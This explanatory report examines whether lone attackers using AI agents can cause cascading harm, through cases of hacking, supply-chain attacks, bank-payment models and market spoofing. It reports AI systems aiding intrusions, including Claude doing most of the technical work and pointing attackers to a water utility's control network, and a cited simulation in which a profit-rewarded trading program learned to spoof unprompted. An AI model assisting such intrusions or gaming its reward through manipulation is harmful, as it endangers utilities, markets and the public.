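Security companies call almost any attacker an "actor", whether a person, a gang or an intelligence service. CyberInsider reports that Google saw one financially motivated actor, which could have been one person or several, build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours.

Police have identified the attacker in only a few cases, including two in Japan. In July 2026 they arrested a 15-year-old boy over an attack on Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service. Tuoi Tre News' *Japanese boy arrested for booting users off streaming service* (2026) reports that he admitted the attack and said he had no grudge against the company. One evening in November 2025 he cancelled 46,812 accounts in under four hours, and the company briefly suspended the service.

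The boy found the flaw himself by studying the company's data traffic, then used ChatGPT to write the program that cancelled the accounts. He had been programming since about the fourth grade. The police account doesn't show whether he needed ChatGPT to write the program or whether it only saved him an evening's work.

The other Japanese case is larger, but police allege that the suspect had accomplices. The Tokyo Reporter's *Tokyo teen accused of using ChatGPT in cyberattack* (2026) covers the arrest of an 18-year-old over a January 2025 attack on the app of Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafés. The suspect was 16 at the time of the attack, which compromised 7.24 million users.

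| Case | Organisations attacked | Evidence about the attacker | One person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | At least 17 | Anthropic describes one criminal but banned several accounts | Presumed |
| Website campaign, October 2026 | More than 1,200 tried, more than 100 entered | NorForge saw control panels and instructions | Presumed |
| 72-hour cloud intrusion | 1 | Sygnia's investigators describe a lone attacker | Presumed |
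| JadePuffer | 1 | Sysdig describes a single hacker | Presumed |
| Google's automated attack | Not given | Comments in the code were in Russian | Unknown |
| Bandai Channel | 1 | Police arrested a boy, who admitted it | Shown |
| Kaikatsu Club | 1 | Police arrested a suspect and allege accomplices | No, if police are right |

The only confirmed lone attacker had one target. For the campaigns with many targets, the evidence of how many people were involved comes from accounts, panels and traces in software, which would look much the same if two people shared a login. This uncertainty matters most for the extortion of 17 organisations. If three people ran it, they averaged fewer than six victims each, and the comparison with a criminal team is much weaker.

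Whether the operator acted alone matters less for the October campaign, because one person could have supplied the few lines of instructions and $5,000 it took. The campaign is good evidence of what an individual could do, even if two people carried it out.

### Many victims without a cascade

These numbers alone don't show that individuals can now do systemic harm, because the harm to each victim may be separate. If a hacker breaks into 100 bakeries one at a time and each closes for a day, the loss is 100 days of trade, and customers buy their bread elsewhere. If the hacker instead disables one company that takes card payments for 10,000 bakeries, the harm cascades, and bakeries that nobody attacked lose trade as well.

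Agents make the first kind of attack easier, which raises the number of targets but doesn't make the harm from each attack spread further. Ten times as many break-ins at separate bakeries cause about ten times the harm. The October campaign fits this pattern, as far as anyone knows.

The 17-organisation extortion comes closer, since people depend on hospitals and emergency services more than on a particular web shop. Patients whose records the criminal stole were harmed without being attacked, so spread was above 1. However, Anthropic doesn't report that any of these services stopped. The criminal's choice of crime may partly explain this. Someone with enough access to steal a hospital's data may also have enough to disrupt the hospital, but an extortionist who only threatens to publish the data doesn't need to.

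Large numbers of affected people can be misleading in the same way. The Bandai Channel attack hit 46,812 accounts through one company, but the subscribers lost access to cartoons, which didn't stop anyone else from working.

Attacking many organisations can cause systemic harm if the victims are substitutes for one another. For example, an attack on all the emergency departments in one region could leave ambulances with nowhere to go. An agent that can work on many targets at once makes this easier to attempt, even if the victims have no supplier in common. But the attacker would have to choose victims by location and time the attacks together. The October hacker's targets were spread over four countries, and the extortionist chose victims opportunistically.

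Stolen payment cards are an intermediate case. The theft of 600,000 card records from 25 companies also costs the banks that issued the cards, although nobody broke into the banks. At a hypothetical $5 per card, replacing them all would cost $3 million. The harm does spread beyond the companies that were breached, but it grows with the number of cards, and a bank replacing cards can still process everyone else's payments.

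## How shared dependencies multiply a single intrusion

Harm from a cyberattack spreads when other people rely on what the attacker damaged. In July 2021 the Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed hundreds of stores because its tills stopped working, although nobody had attacked Coop. Extortionists had spread ransomware through software from the American company Kaseya, and a firm that looked after Coop's tills used that software. Kaseya was a shared dependency, meaning something that many organisations rely on. A shared dependency can be a program, a supplier, a service or, in financial markets, a price.

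### Routes from one target to many

Widely used software is the most familiar shared dependency. When someone finds a serious flaw in a program, everyone who runs it is exposed at the same time. *Hot topics* (2026), a running list of warnings from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), includes critical flaws in the programming languages PHP, in October 2026, and Java, in November. Much business software depends on one or the other.

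A flaw like this harms nobody until an attacker uses it to break into a system, and harming 1,000 organisations takes 1,000 break-ins. AI agents help the attacker by doing much of that work. The automated system that Google described in November 2026 started from this kind of flaw.

Attackers can avoid breaking into each victim separately by tampering with software that victims then install themselves. Most modern programs contain free components from online libraries. The Swiss NCSC reported that in two campaigns in late 2025, attackers compromised more than a thousand such components, which together had hundreds of millions of downloads a month.

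Attackers can also reach many firms through a common supplier, because companies that maintain other firms' computers need access to them. Kaseya estimated that a ransomware attack had compromised fewer than 60 of its direct customers. But many of those customers managed computers for other firms, so the ransomware reached up to 1,500 businesses.

An attacker who disables a shared service can harm the organizations that rely on it without breaking into their systems. In February 2024, ransomware shut down Change Healthcare, a company that passes bills between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. The hospitals' own computers still worked, but many hospitals couldn't get paid. When the American Hospital Association surveyed its members the following month, 94% reported financial damage and 74% reported effects on patient care.

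These routes require different defences. A pharmacy can install updates promptly and limit its suppliers' access to its systems, but it could not have kept Change Healthcare running by securing its own computers.

### One intrusion, 300 victims

Suppose a supplier has 1,000 customers, and an intruder hides harmful code in one of its updates. If 30% of the customers install the update before the supplier notices and issues a fix, the number of victims is

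*1,000 customers × 30% exposed = 300 victims*

and all of them come from one intrusion. At the success rate of the October 2026 website campaign, reaching 300 victims one by one would take about 3,600 attempts and, at $50 per break-in, cost $15,000.

The total harm from an intrusion depends on how much each victim loses as well as on the number of victims. Suppose an attack on a supplier reaches 300 other victims. If the supplier loses $100,000 and each victim loses $2,000, the total loss is $700,000. Spread, the total loss divided by the supplier's own, is then 7. If each victim loses only $20 of an employee's time, the total is $106,000 and spread is 1.06, so the 300 victims add only 6% to the supplier's loss.

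An intrusion can also reach many more firms than the first count of victims suggests. If each of the 300 initial victims looks after computers for 20 other firms, as some of Kaseya's customers did, another 6,000 firms could be at risk. The number harmed depends on how quickly somebody stops the spread.

The exposed share, 30% in this example, depends heavily on timing. For ordinary flaws, faster updates reduce it, and the Swiss agency advises organisations to install critical updates for internet-facing systems within 24 hours. But when an attacker has tampered with the update, the customers who install it fastest are harmed. If everyone waited three days and the supplier noticed the tampering after two, there would be no victims. A customer usually can't tell in advance which kind of update has arrived.

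The example also assumes the intrusion succeeds. If the attacker had a 1% chance of getting into the supplier and planting the code, the expected number of victims would be only 3. AI agents could raise that chance, or make it practical to try many suppliers.

### Individuals who had this reach before AI

Individuals and very small groups were causing harm on this scale decades before AI agents were available to the public. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, or self-copying program, onto the early internet. The usual estimate is that it infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of those connected, but that figure is uncertain. The programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, later wrote that someone had guessed there were 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected a tenth of them.

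The Morris worm crashed computers at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. The appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction put the cost of dealing with the worm at from $200 to more than $53,000 per site.

Few people in 1988 had the skill to write Morris's worm, but much of the harm came from a mistake. According to the court, Morris meant the worm to be hard to notice but underestimated how often it would copy itself onto the same machine, and the copies overwhelmed the computers. The worm also spread widely because many machines ran closely related software, so a method that worked on one worked on thousands. Morris and a friend tried to send out instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late.

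Mirai took less skill and reached far more machines. It was a botnet, a network of infected devices that its owners can command, made up largely of home routers, cameras and video recorders. Researchers led by Manos Antonakakis measured a peak of about 600,000 devices. Paras Jha, a student at Rutgers University, built it in 2016 with two other men of about 20. The three had got into botnets through the video game Minecraft, where server operators could win customers by knocking a rival's server offline.

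After Jha published the code, other people built their own versions, and one of these caused the best-known damage. On 21 October 2016, it disrupted Dyn, a company that directed internet users to its clients' websites, and for several hours many people couldn't reach Twitter, Netflix or PayPal. The attackers had wanted to take Sony's PlayStation network offline, according to the US Justice Department, which later obtained a guilty plea from someone who had been a minor at the time.

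Mirai's makers were competent programmers, but they didn't need to discover anything rare, because the devices they infected still had their factory passwords. The attack's scale came mostly from manufacturers selling huge numbers of devices with the same few passwords and from many large websites relying on Dyn alone. The rest was luck, since the attackers cut off Twitter while trying to annoy gamers.

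The breach of PowerSchool, whose software holds student records for schools across North America, took the least skill of all. Matthew Lane, a 19-year-old student in Massachusetts, got in with a stolen login in 2024. PowerSchool then received a demand for about $2.85 million in Bitcoin, with a threat to release data on more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers. The company paid a ransom, but months later extortionists contacted individual school districts with data from the same breach. A court sentenced Lane to four years in prison and ordered him to pay about $14 million in restitution.

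Lane was lucky to have a working login, but most of his reach came from the system's design, which let one support account access the records of thousands of school districts. He stole records on a huge scale but didn't cause an outage, so schools stayed open and teachers could still take the register.

AI would have changed these cases by different amounts. Someone without Morris's ability might now get an agent to do much of the programming he did. Mirai's makers could already program, so an agent would mainly have saved them time. Lane needed a password, and people can buy stolen passwords without using AI.

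The three cases show that one person's reach depends heavily on what other people have built, and that an attacker can hit a systemic target without aiming at one. Morris didn't want the result he got and, if the Justice Department is right, neither did the people who disrupted Dyn. The cases aren't evidence of a trend toward easier attacks, because they are famous for having worked, and nobody knows how many students tried something similar and failed.

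### How a stopped bank would affect other banks

Payment networks are a more serious case, because banks depend on each other's money every day. The most detailed public estimate of how far harm could spread through them is *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2020), by Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They call it a pre-mortem because it examines a disaster that hasn't happened.

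Eisenbach and colleagues used records from Fedwire, the system American banks use to send each other large sums, to model a day when an attacked bank could receive payments but not send any. This hurts other banks because they fund much of what they pay out with payments they receive the same day.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank starts the day with $2 billion, expects $10 billion from the attacked bank and owes $9 billion to others. On a normal day it would finish with $3 billion. If the $10 billion doesn't arrive, the bank is $7 billion short and must borrow or miss its own payments. Meanwhile, money from everyone else piles up at the attacked bank, where nobody can use it.

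If one of the five most active banks had stopped sending payments, an average of 38% of the network, measured by bank assets and excluding the attacked bank, would have ended the day with reserves far below their usual level.

In a harsher version, banks notice that something is wrong and hold on to their cash. Missed payments then total more than 2.5 times the daily GDP of the United States. This comparison overstates the harm, because GDP measures production and a missed payment may go through the next day. But a company that can't pay its staff or suppliers on time could still be in trouble.

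The 38% figure describes the effect of a successful attack, and the study doesn't estimate how likely one is. The five most active banks are probably among the best-defended companies in the world, and someone with $5,000 of model usage is unlikely to stop one of them from sending payments for a day.

But Eisenbach and colleagues also found that trouble starting at banks with less than $10 billion in assets can impair a significant part of the system. Outside technology providers add to the risk because they connect banks that otherwise have little to do with each other. A provider that serves many small banks would be a more plausible target for an individual attacker than one of the largest banks, although how much more plausible is unknown.

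### AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure

Attackers are now using AI agents against organisations that provide essential services. The public evidence is weaker than headlines suggest, partly because breaking into a water company's computers does not necessarily interrupt the water supply.

On 24 November 2026, NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* announced Switzerland's first confirmed cases, which affected companies and infrastructure operators in at least two sectors. Every attack the agency knew about at that point had succeeded. Two days later, its director, Florian Schütz, said that four of five confirmed attacks had succeeded, including two of the three against infrastructure operators (Constantin, 2026, *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*).

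Switzerland confirmed that attackers using AI agents got into the IT systems of two infrastructure operators. Schütz said there had been no major outages, and nobody reported that the electricity or water had stopped. The attackers used a type of agent software that anyone can find online, but the agency didn't know who they were, so these cases aren't evidence of what one person did.

According to Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026), the agency had revised its count again by 2 December, confirming attacks on ten institutions. Three attacks succeeded, hitting a cantonal authority (cantons are Switzerland's regions), an educational institution and an IT service provider. Five other cantonal authorities and two financial companies kept the attackers out.

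The success rate seems to have dropped from 80% to 30% in under a week, but the two counts may cover different victims. The five early cases included small and medium-sized companies that had come forward, and the later list doesn't appear to include them. Without them, the infrastructure total would have gone from two successes in three attacks to three in ten, so the two counts would be consistent. The agency hasn't confirmed this explanation. Organisations are also more likely to notice a break-in than a failed attempt, so the earliest reports of a new kind of attack probably overstate how often it works.

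The agency received 200 mandatory reports of attacks on critical infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about 33 a month from all causes. If AI agents continued to carry out ten attacks every few weeks, they would account for a sizeable share of such attacks.

The IT service provider matters most here because such a company may have access to its customers' systems, though there are no reports of harm to this provider's customers. The effects are clearer at the University of Lugano, which disclosed its breach. The attackers took data on about 8,000 users, and the university's director of operations considered identity theft the biggest remaining danger.

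An attack in Mexico came closer to physical equipment. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* dates it to January 2026, during a wider campaign against Mexican government bodies. The attack targeted Monterrey's water utility, which serves roughly five million people, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026).

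*AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, a security company that helped investigate, describes a significant compromise of the utility's office network, followed by an attempt to cross into the network that controls its equipment. Claude did most of the technical work and identified the control network as part of critical infrastructure without being told. The attempt to cross over failed, as ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) confirms.

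This case is better evidence of the knowledge AI can give an attacker than of the harm it can help one do. Control systems are a specialised field, and Jay Deen of Dragos told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that the AI had quickly made sense of an unfamiliar one and started working out ways to reach it. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, reports in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* that the attack progressed from entering the office network to pursuing the control network within hours. Someone who would once have overlooked the control system, or not known what it was, might now have an agent that points it out.

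The attacker's level of expertise is less certain. WaterISAC refers to an attacker with "no demonstrated OT expertise", where OT means operational technology, the computers that run machinery. ThreatDown, a company that sells security products, goes further and describes an attacker with no background in such systems. But nobody has identified the attacker, so their training and work history are unknown.

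It also isn't clear whether the attacker was one person. Cybersecurity Dive calls the attacker a group, while Claims Journal (2026), in a report on the wider campaign, describes a single hacker who turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems. Even if the attacker had broken into the control network, cutting off anyone's water would still have required working out how the equipment behaved and changing it without the staff noticing and reversing the change.

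In November 2026 CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency team, warned that AI-assisted attackers had caused unauthorised payments at financial companies and at technology providers that support government-linked payments. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) explains that the attackers tampered with business records and approvals, and legitimate systems then sent the money as usual.

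CERT-In didn't disclose the sums, but the Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre, another government body, described unauthorised transactions worth several crore rupees. One crore is 10 million rupees, or around $100,000, so the amounts could be serious for a small lender but trivial for the payment system.

In the Indian cases, the intruders went beyond gaining access and stole money from the victims' accounts, but there is no report that payments stopped for anyone else. The thefts depended on the payment systems continuing to work. A payment provider that loses its clients' trust could still cause wider disruption, for instance if clients suspended payments while checking their records.

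There is also no good evidence that an individual was responsible. CERT-In hasn't attributed the unauthorised payments to anyone. Earlier in November it had blamed a group called Crafty Falcon for a wave of AI-driven attacks on Indian financial firms. It found that AI agents used in one campaign against Indian companies had cut the time between entry and final damage from days to a few hours, which leaves much less time to stop a fraudulent payment.

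Britain's cybersecurity agency found that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September 2026 and that some had caused downtime on internet-facing services, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Downtime could mean anything from an afternoon's slowdown at an online shop to a hospital losing its booking system, so this finding alone doesn't show that harm cascaded.

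### What stops a cascade

The Monterrey attack shows why utilities keep their office computers apart from the ones that run machinery. Employees open emails and browse the web on office computers, so intruders often get into those first. If the two networks are properly separated, an intruder who controls the accounts department's computers still can't close a valve.

Separating office networks from the systems that run machinery doesn't always keep a service running. In May 2021 ransomware hit the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down itself, partly because it feared that the attack would spread, and kept it closed for about five days. Drivers queued for petrol although nobody had attacked the machinery. An operator needs to be confident that its networks are separate to keep working during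 an attack.

Workers can run some services by hand if an attack disrupts them. In December 2015, attackers whom the US government has linked to Russian military intelligence cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers went to the substations and switched the electricity back on manually, so the blackout lasted an afternoon and evening.

Manual operation requires enough staff who know how to do it. A water company can send someone to open a valve, but no bank has enough clerks to process a day's payments on paper. Services that were digital from the start may have no manual version.

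Backups help after an attack that destroys or locks data. When ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in 2019, the company refused to pay, ran some of its plants manually and restored its systems from backups. The attack still cost it tens of millions of dollars. Backups can't undo theft, so they could not have helped PowerSchool once an intruder had copied its student records.

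Redundancy, meaning a second way of doing the same job, is the most direct protection against the failure of a common service. A website that used another provider alongside Dyn was much more likely to stay reachable during the 2016 attack. The benefit depends on how likely the two providers are to fail together. If each is down on 1% of days and their failures are unrelated, both will be down on 0.01% of days. If both run on the same flawed software, a single attack could stop them together, and both could be down on close to 1% of days.

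Companies often can't check whether their suppliers share a dependency, because they don't know which programs and services those suppliers rely on. Redundancy also costs money every day and is rarely needed. A large bank may pay for a second provider, but a small school district is unlikely to pay for two student-record systems.

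## How a single trader can move prices with orders

A price can be a shared dependency too. Pension funds use share prices to value people's savings, lenders use them to decide whether a loan is still safe, and trading programs buy and sell based on them. Someone who moves a price can therefore harm people they have never dealt with, without breaking into anything.

### How orders become prices

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of everyone's unfilled offers to buy and sell. A trade happens when somebody accepts the best price on the other side. Buying uses up the cheapest offers to sell first, so a large enough purchase pushes the price up.

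The size of the order needed to move a share's price depends on how many other people are trading it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sellers of a rarely traded share are offering 100 shares at $10.00, another 100 at $10.10, and so on in ten-cent steps. Someone who buys the 500 cheapest shares pays $5,100, and the next share costs $10.50, which is 5% above the starting price. For a heavily traded share, sellers might offer 50,000 shares at each one-cent step. Raising that price by 5% would take 2.5 million shares and about $25.6 million, roughly 5,000 times as much money.

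A trader who pushes a price up by buying shares still has to sell them, and selling pushes the price back down. To profit, a manipulator needs other people to trade at the false price. One way to attract such trades is spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that others see false demand or supply.

Honest traders also routinely cancel orders, so a spoofing case depends on what the trader intended. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) cites guidance from the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), that reckless trading alone does not count as spoofing.

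Many of the traders that react to false orders are programs. Some treat a build-up of sell orders as a sign that the price is about to fall, and they lower their bids or sell within milliseconds. Others keep related prices in line. If futures on a share index become cheaper than the shares, these programs buy the futures and sell the shares until the gap closes. They do this even if false orders caused the futures to fall, so false orders in one market can lower prices in another.

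### What Navinder Sarao admitted

The best-known spoofer is Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded partly from his home in Hounslow, west London. He dealt mostly in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The E-mini market is one of the most liquid in the world.

In the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), Sarao admitted placing thousands of orders between 2009 and 2014 that he never meant to execute. He placed some with mouse clicks and others with automated programs. Their combined face value varied over time from about $1 million to hundreds of millions. Other traders reacted thousands of times, and he then frequently made real trades at the price he had distorted.

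He admitted an unlawful gain of at least $12.9 million. Three quarters of it came from one program, which he switched on 3,653 times, earning about $2,600 per use on average. Fortune (2016) put his reported earnings from manipulation higher, at $40 million, and Bloomberg's *U.S. Recommends No Jail Time for Flash Crash Trader* gives £45 million ($58.5 million) for all his trading, most of which he lost to fraudsters. The gain he admitted is less than a quarter of Bloomberg's total, but it covers only four techniques.

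Sarao needed much more money than the hacker who spent $5,000 on AI agents in October 2026. One morning in March 2014 he placed sell orders with a face value of about $140 million and cancelled them all an hour and a half later. Futures traders put down only a deposit, but if his broker had required even 5%, he would have needed $7 million.

In a parallel civil case, Sarao admitted to the CFTC (2016) that he had successfully manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash". The proposed settlement included more than $38 million in penalties and a permanent trading ban. The criminal charges carried a combined maximum sentence of 380 years, but Sarao helped the government find other market cheats. In January 2020 a judge gave him a year of home detention on top of the four months he had already spent in jail, according to the Los Angeles Times'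 *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

### The crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices were already down about 4% that afternoon on bad economic news from Europe. They then fell another 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered, all in about half an hour. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a 9% fall and an almost identical rebound within 36 minutes, which slightly overstates how sudden the collapse was.

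The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, at the time its largest drop within a day. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017) reports that some shares lost nearly all their value while others rose more than a thousandfold.

Markets lost $1 trillion in five minutes, but investors who didn't sell soon recovered most of their losses. People who sold at the bottom, whether by choice or through automatic orders, lost real money. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from earlier levels, but they let smaller discrepancies stand, including sales at half price.

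In a joint report that autumn, the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, traced the crash to a mutual fund company that had started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion, through an automated program. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though hardly anyone new was buying.

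In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit". He described a huge sale hitting nervous markets where sellers were already struggling to find buyers, and traders then spreading the shock from one market to the next within minutes. The joint report didn't mention Sarao, whom prosecutors charged five years later.

### Whether one trader could have caused it

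When the CFTC sued Sarao in 2015, it argued that he had helped create an imbalance between buyers and sellers that was one of the conditions behind the crash. The claim has some support, because he admitted that on 6 May his main program's false orders averaged more than 20% of all sell orders in the book while it was on. Fortune put their value at about $200 million. Traders who saw that many sell orders on an already bad day had a reason to stop buying.

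But the mutual fund company's sales were real, and it was selling about 20 times as much. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because false orders move prices by being visible, while real sales move them by using up buyers. The timing also counts against Sarao as the main cause, since by the CFTC's own account he switched off his main program shortly before the steepest part of the fall.

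Sarao also used this program on 4 and 5 May and kept using it until 2014. If his orders alone could crash the market, it should have crashed more than once. They may still have made a difference on a day when the market was unusually fragile.

Academic work mostly points to causes other than Sarao. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues sorted the more than 15,000 accounts that traded E-minis on the day of the crash into six types and concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the heavy selling. They did this work before Sarao was charged, so it doesn't test his role. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) collects other explanations from the same period. One is a feedback loop that can start without a manipulator, in which a sharp drop in trading makes prices less informative, and this makes people less willing to trade.

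Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin used detailed records of the day's orders to test whether Sarao's spoofing caused the crash. They judged this highly unlikely and blamed the state of the market combined with the mutual fund company's sale.

BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* reported that Sarao's share of the blame was still a matter of "considerable debate" when the court sentenced him. The evidence fits a small contribution better than a decisive one. He admitted manipulating prices on the day of the crash, when he made about $900,000, but he did not admit causing the crash in either his plea or his settlement with the CFTC.

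### Day traders in quiet stocks

Two American cases from 2026 are more typical of what one person does with a brokerage account. In April the SEC sued Harsh Patel, a day trader who had lived in Puerto Rico. It alleges that he made more than $5 million by manipulating hundreds of stocks on more than a thousand occasions between May 2021 and January 2024 (SEC, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

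According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2026), Patel typically bought a thinly traded stock quickly enough to raise its price, posted buy orders he didn't mean to fill, and sold while the price was still high. One afternoon in May 2021, the price of AeroCentury, a small aircraft-leasing company, rose about 16% in 11 minutes. Patel allegedly accounted for around half of the trading in the stock during that time. He had bought more than $250,000 of shares and made $19,456.

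The other trader, Mingran Wang of California, pleaded guilty in June 2026 to one count of securities fraud, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The scheme involved more than 3,000 instances of spoofing, and he agreed to forfeit more than $1.3 million. The court scheduled his sentencing for 30 September. He also settled with the SEC (2026), which alleged that he had manipulated more than 150 thinly traded American depositary receipts, certificates that let Americans invest in foreign companies.

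The SEC's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) gives an example of how small these markets can be. Over two days in January 2023, Wang allegedly moved the price of receipts in Mabuchi Motor, a Japanese company. He bought and sold 4,400 of them, worth about $30,000, and made $1,270. His orders set off every trade on both days, so his activity made up 100% of the trading volume.

| Trader | Legal position | What he traded | Gain | Occasions | Average gain |
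|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarao | Pleaded guilty | Mostly one very busy futures contract | At least $12.9 million | 3,653 uses of his main program | $2,600 per use of that program |
| Patel | SEC allegations | More than 400 securities | More than $5 million | More than 1,000 | Around $5,000 |
| Wang | Pleaded guilty | More than 150 receipts | $1.3 million | More than 3,000 | About $430 |

Whoever traded with these men at a false price lost money, but the harm in the two recent cases could not easily spread. Mabuchi's main shares trade in Tokyo, and there is no obvious reason a $30,000 purchase in America would affect their price. The company could still make motors and pay its staff.

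One person can move the price of an obscure, thinly traded stock, but the damage is usually limited because few people depend on that price. Moving the S&P 500 for long would affect far more people, but it takes enormous sums. One person can do wider damage when a much larger system relies on a thinly traded price.

### A thin price inside a larger system

Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency exchange that ran on smart contracts, programs that carry out trades and loans automatically. Customers could borrow against the value of their holdings. Mango's software took the price of its own token, MNGO, from other exchanges where few people traded it.

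In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg built up a large position in the token MNGO on Mango Markets, a crypto exchange, and bought large amounts of it on other exchanges. Its price rose more than tenfold in under an hour. Mango's software valued his position at the new price and let him borrow and withdraw about $110 million of other customers' deposits. He later returned about $67 million.

Eisenberg needed millions of dollars to start, and he said publicly that he had worked with a team, so he may not have acted alone. He also maintained that everything he did was legal because the platform's rules allowed it.

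A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him on one charge and threw out the convictions on the other two, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). The acquittal was on the wire fraud charge, for which the judge found no evidence that Eisenberg had made a false statement to Mango.

The judge threw out the other two convictions, for commodities fraud and manipulation, because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that the links to New York were too weak. One was an investor in Poughkeepsie who had tried and failed to withdraw tokens. The judge did not accept that Mango's code made everything lawful. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025),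 he did not think that what the code allowed was relevant to trades that moved prices on other exchanges. The ruling left prosecutors free to try Eisenberg again on the two charges.

The harm spread to people who had no dealings with Eisenberg, such as the Poughkeepsie investor, who lost access to their money because a program relied on a false price. Still, the loss was largely confined to Mango and its customers. A lending platform that used an average price over several hours, or capped loans against its own token, would have been much harder to empty this way.

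### What trading halts do

Stock exchanges can stop trading when prices move too far too fast. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. Since the flash crash, exchanges have also paused individual stocks for five minutes after sudden moves.

A pause in trading gives people time to find out whether a fall has a real cause, and gives buyers time to come back. It can be very short. During the flash crash, the E-mini's exchange automatically paused trading in it for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon afterwards.

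Trading halts don't always work as planned. On 24 August 2015, shares in six of 41 very large companies fell more than 20% soon after the market opened, but the market-wide halt never started. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces an SEC analysis, explains that the S&P 500 was still partly based on the previous day's closing prices, so the index hadn't fallen by the 7% needed to trigger the halt. Exchanges paused trading in individual funds and shares more than 1,200 times that day, which may have made it harder for traders to bring related prices back into line.

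A halt also doesn't identify a manipulator or undo earlier trades, and it doesn't help against small distortions. Wang's false sell orders lowered the asking price of Mabuchi's receipts by less than 5%. Brokers and regulators have to catch movements like that by examining the orders afterwards.

### What limits a lone manipulator

The SEC alleges that brokers quickly noticed Patel's manipulation. One explained to him by telephone in May 2021 how his trading was manipulating prices, and others later restricted or closed his accounts. He allegedly continued until January 2024 through accounts in other people's names. Surveillance can therefore detect manipulation long before anyone stops it. But investigators have a record of every order, tied to an account, which is much more than they usually have on a hacker.

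This record matters less to someone who wants to do damage and doesn't mind getting caught. But that person would still need enough money to move a price that many people depend on, and could lose it all in the attempt.

None of these manipulators needed advanced technology. Sarao did some of his spoofing by hand, and Patel and Wang allegedly used ordinary brokerage accounts. Spoofing is also not limited to lone traders. *Learning Not to Spoof* cites evidence that it was widespread on the Korea Exchange. The paper also cites a record $920 million settlement in 2020, which was reached with the bank JPMorgan Chase.

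There appears to be no published case in which off-the-shelf AI made this kind of manipulation more effective. Sarao's trading ended years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the scheme Wang admitted and the one Patel is accused of both began in 2021. The closest evidence is a simulation in *Learning Not to Spoof*, in which a trading program rewarded only for profit learned to spoof without being told to. But the program was specially trained, and the simulated market had no broker who could close its account.

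AI could plausibly save a manipulator some work. Sarao paid a programmer to build one of his tools, and an AI agent could probably write something similar today. It could also watch more stocks than one person can. Ten times as many attempts would have brought Wang $13 million if he had kept up his average of $430 each, but would also have given his brokers ten times as many suspicious orders to find. An agent can't supply the deposit for a $140 million order or make the S&P 500 easier to move. Someone without that money might do better to mislead traders with false news or a forged document, which costs almost nothing to produce.

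## How AI-made falsehoods have been used to move prices

Writing a false news story is the easiest part of making money from one. For the scheme to profit, somebody has to believe the story, and it has to reach other traders through a channel they trust and lead them to buy or sell. The person who invented it also has to trade, and close the position before anyone corrects the story.

AI mainly speeds up the first step, writing the falsehood, because a chatbot can write an article or a business letter in seconds. It can also make a forged letter a little more convincing by getting the wording and layout right. It can produce many versions of a story, but that doesn't make a news agency carry any of them, and it doesn't give anyone money to trade with.

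The profit depends on how far the price moves and how much money the person has riding on it:

*gain = value of the position × price change before closing it*

Someone with a $200,000 bet against a company's shares makes $100,000 if the price halves. They would need a $50 million bet to make the same amount from a 0.2% fall in a share index. A person with modest savings therefore has more to gain from a lie about one company than from a lie about the whole economy.

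### The Emulex hoax

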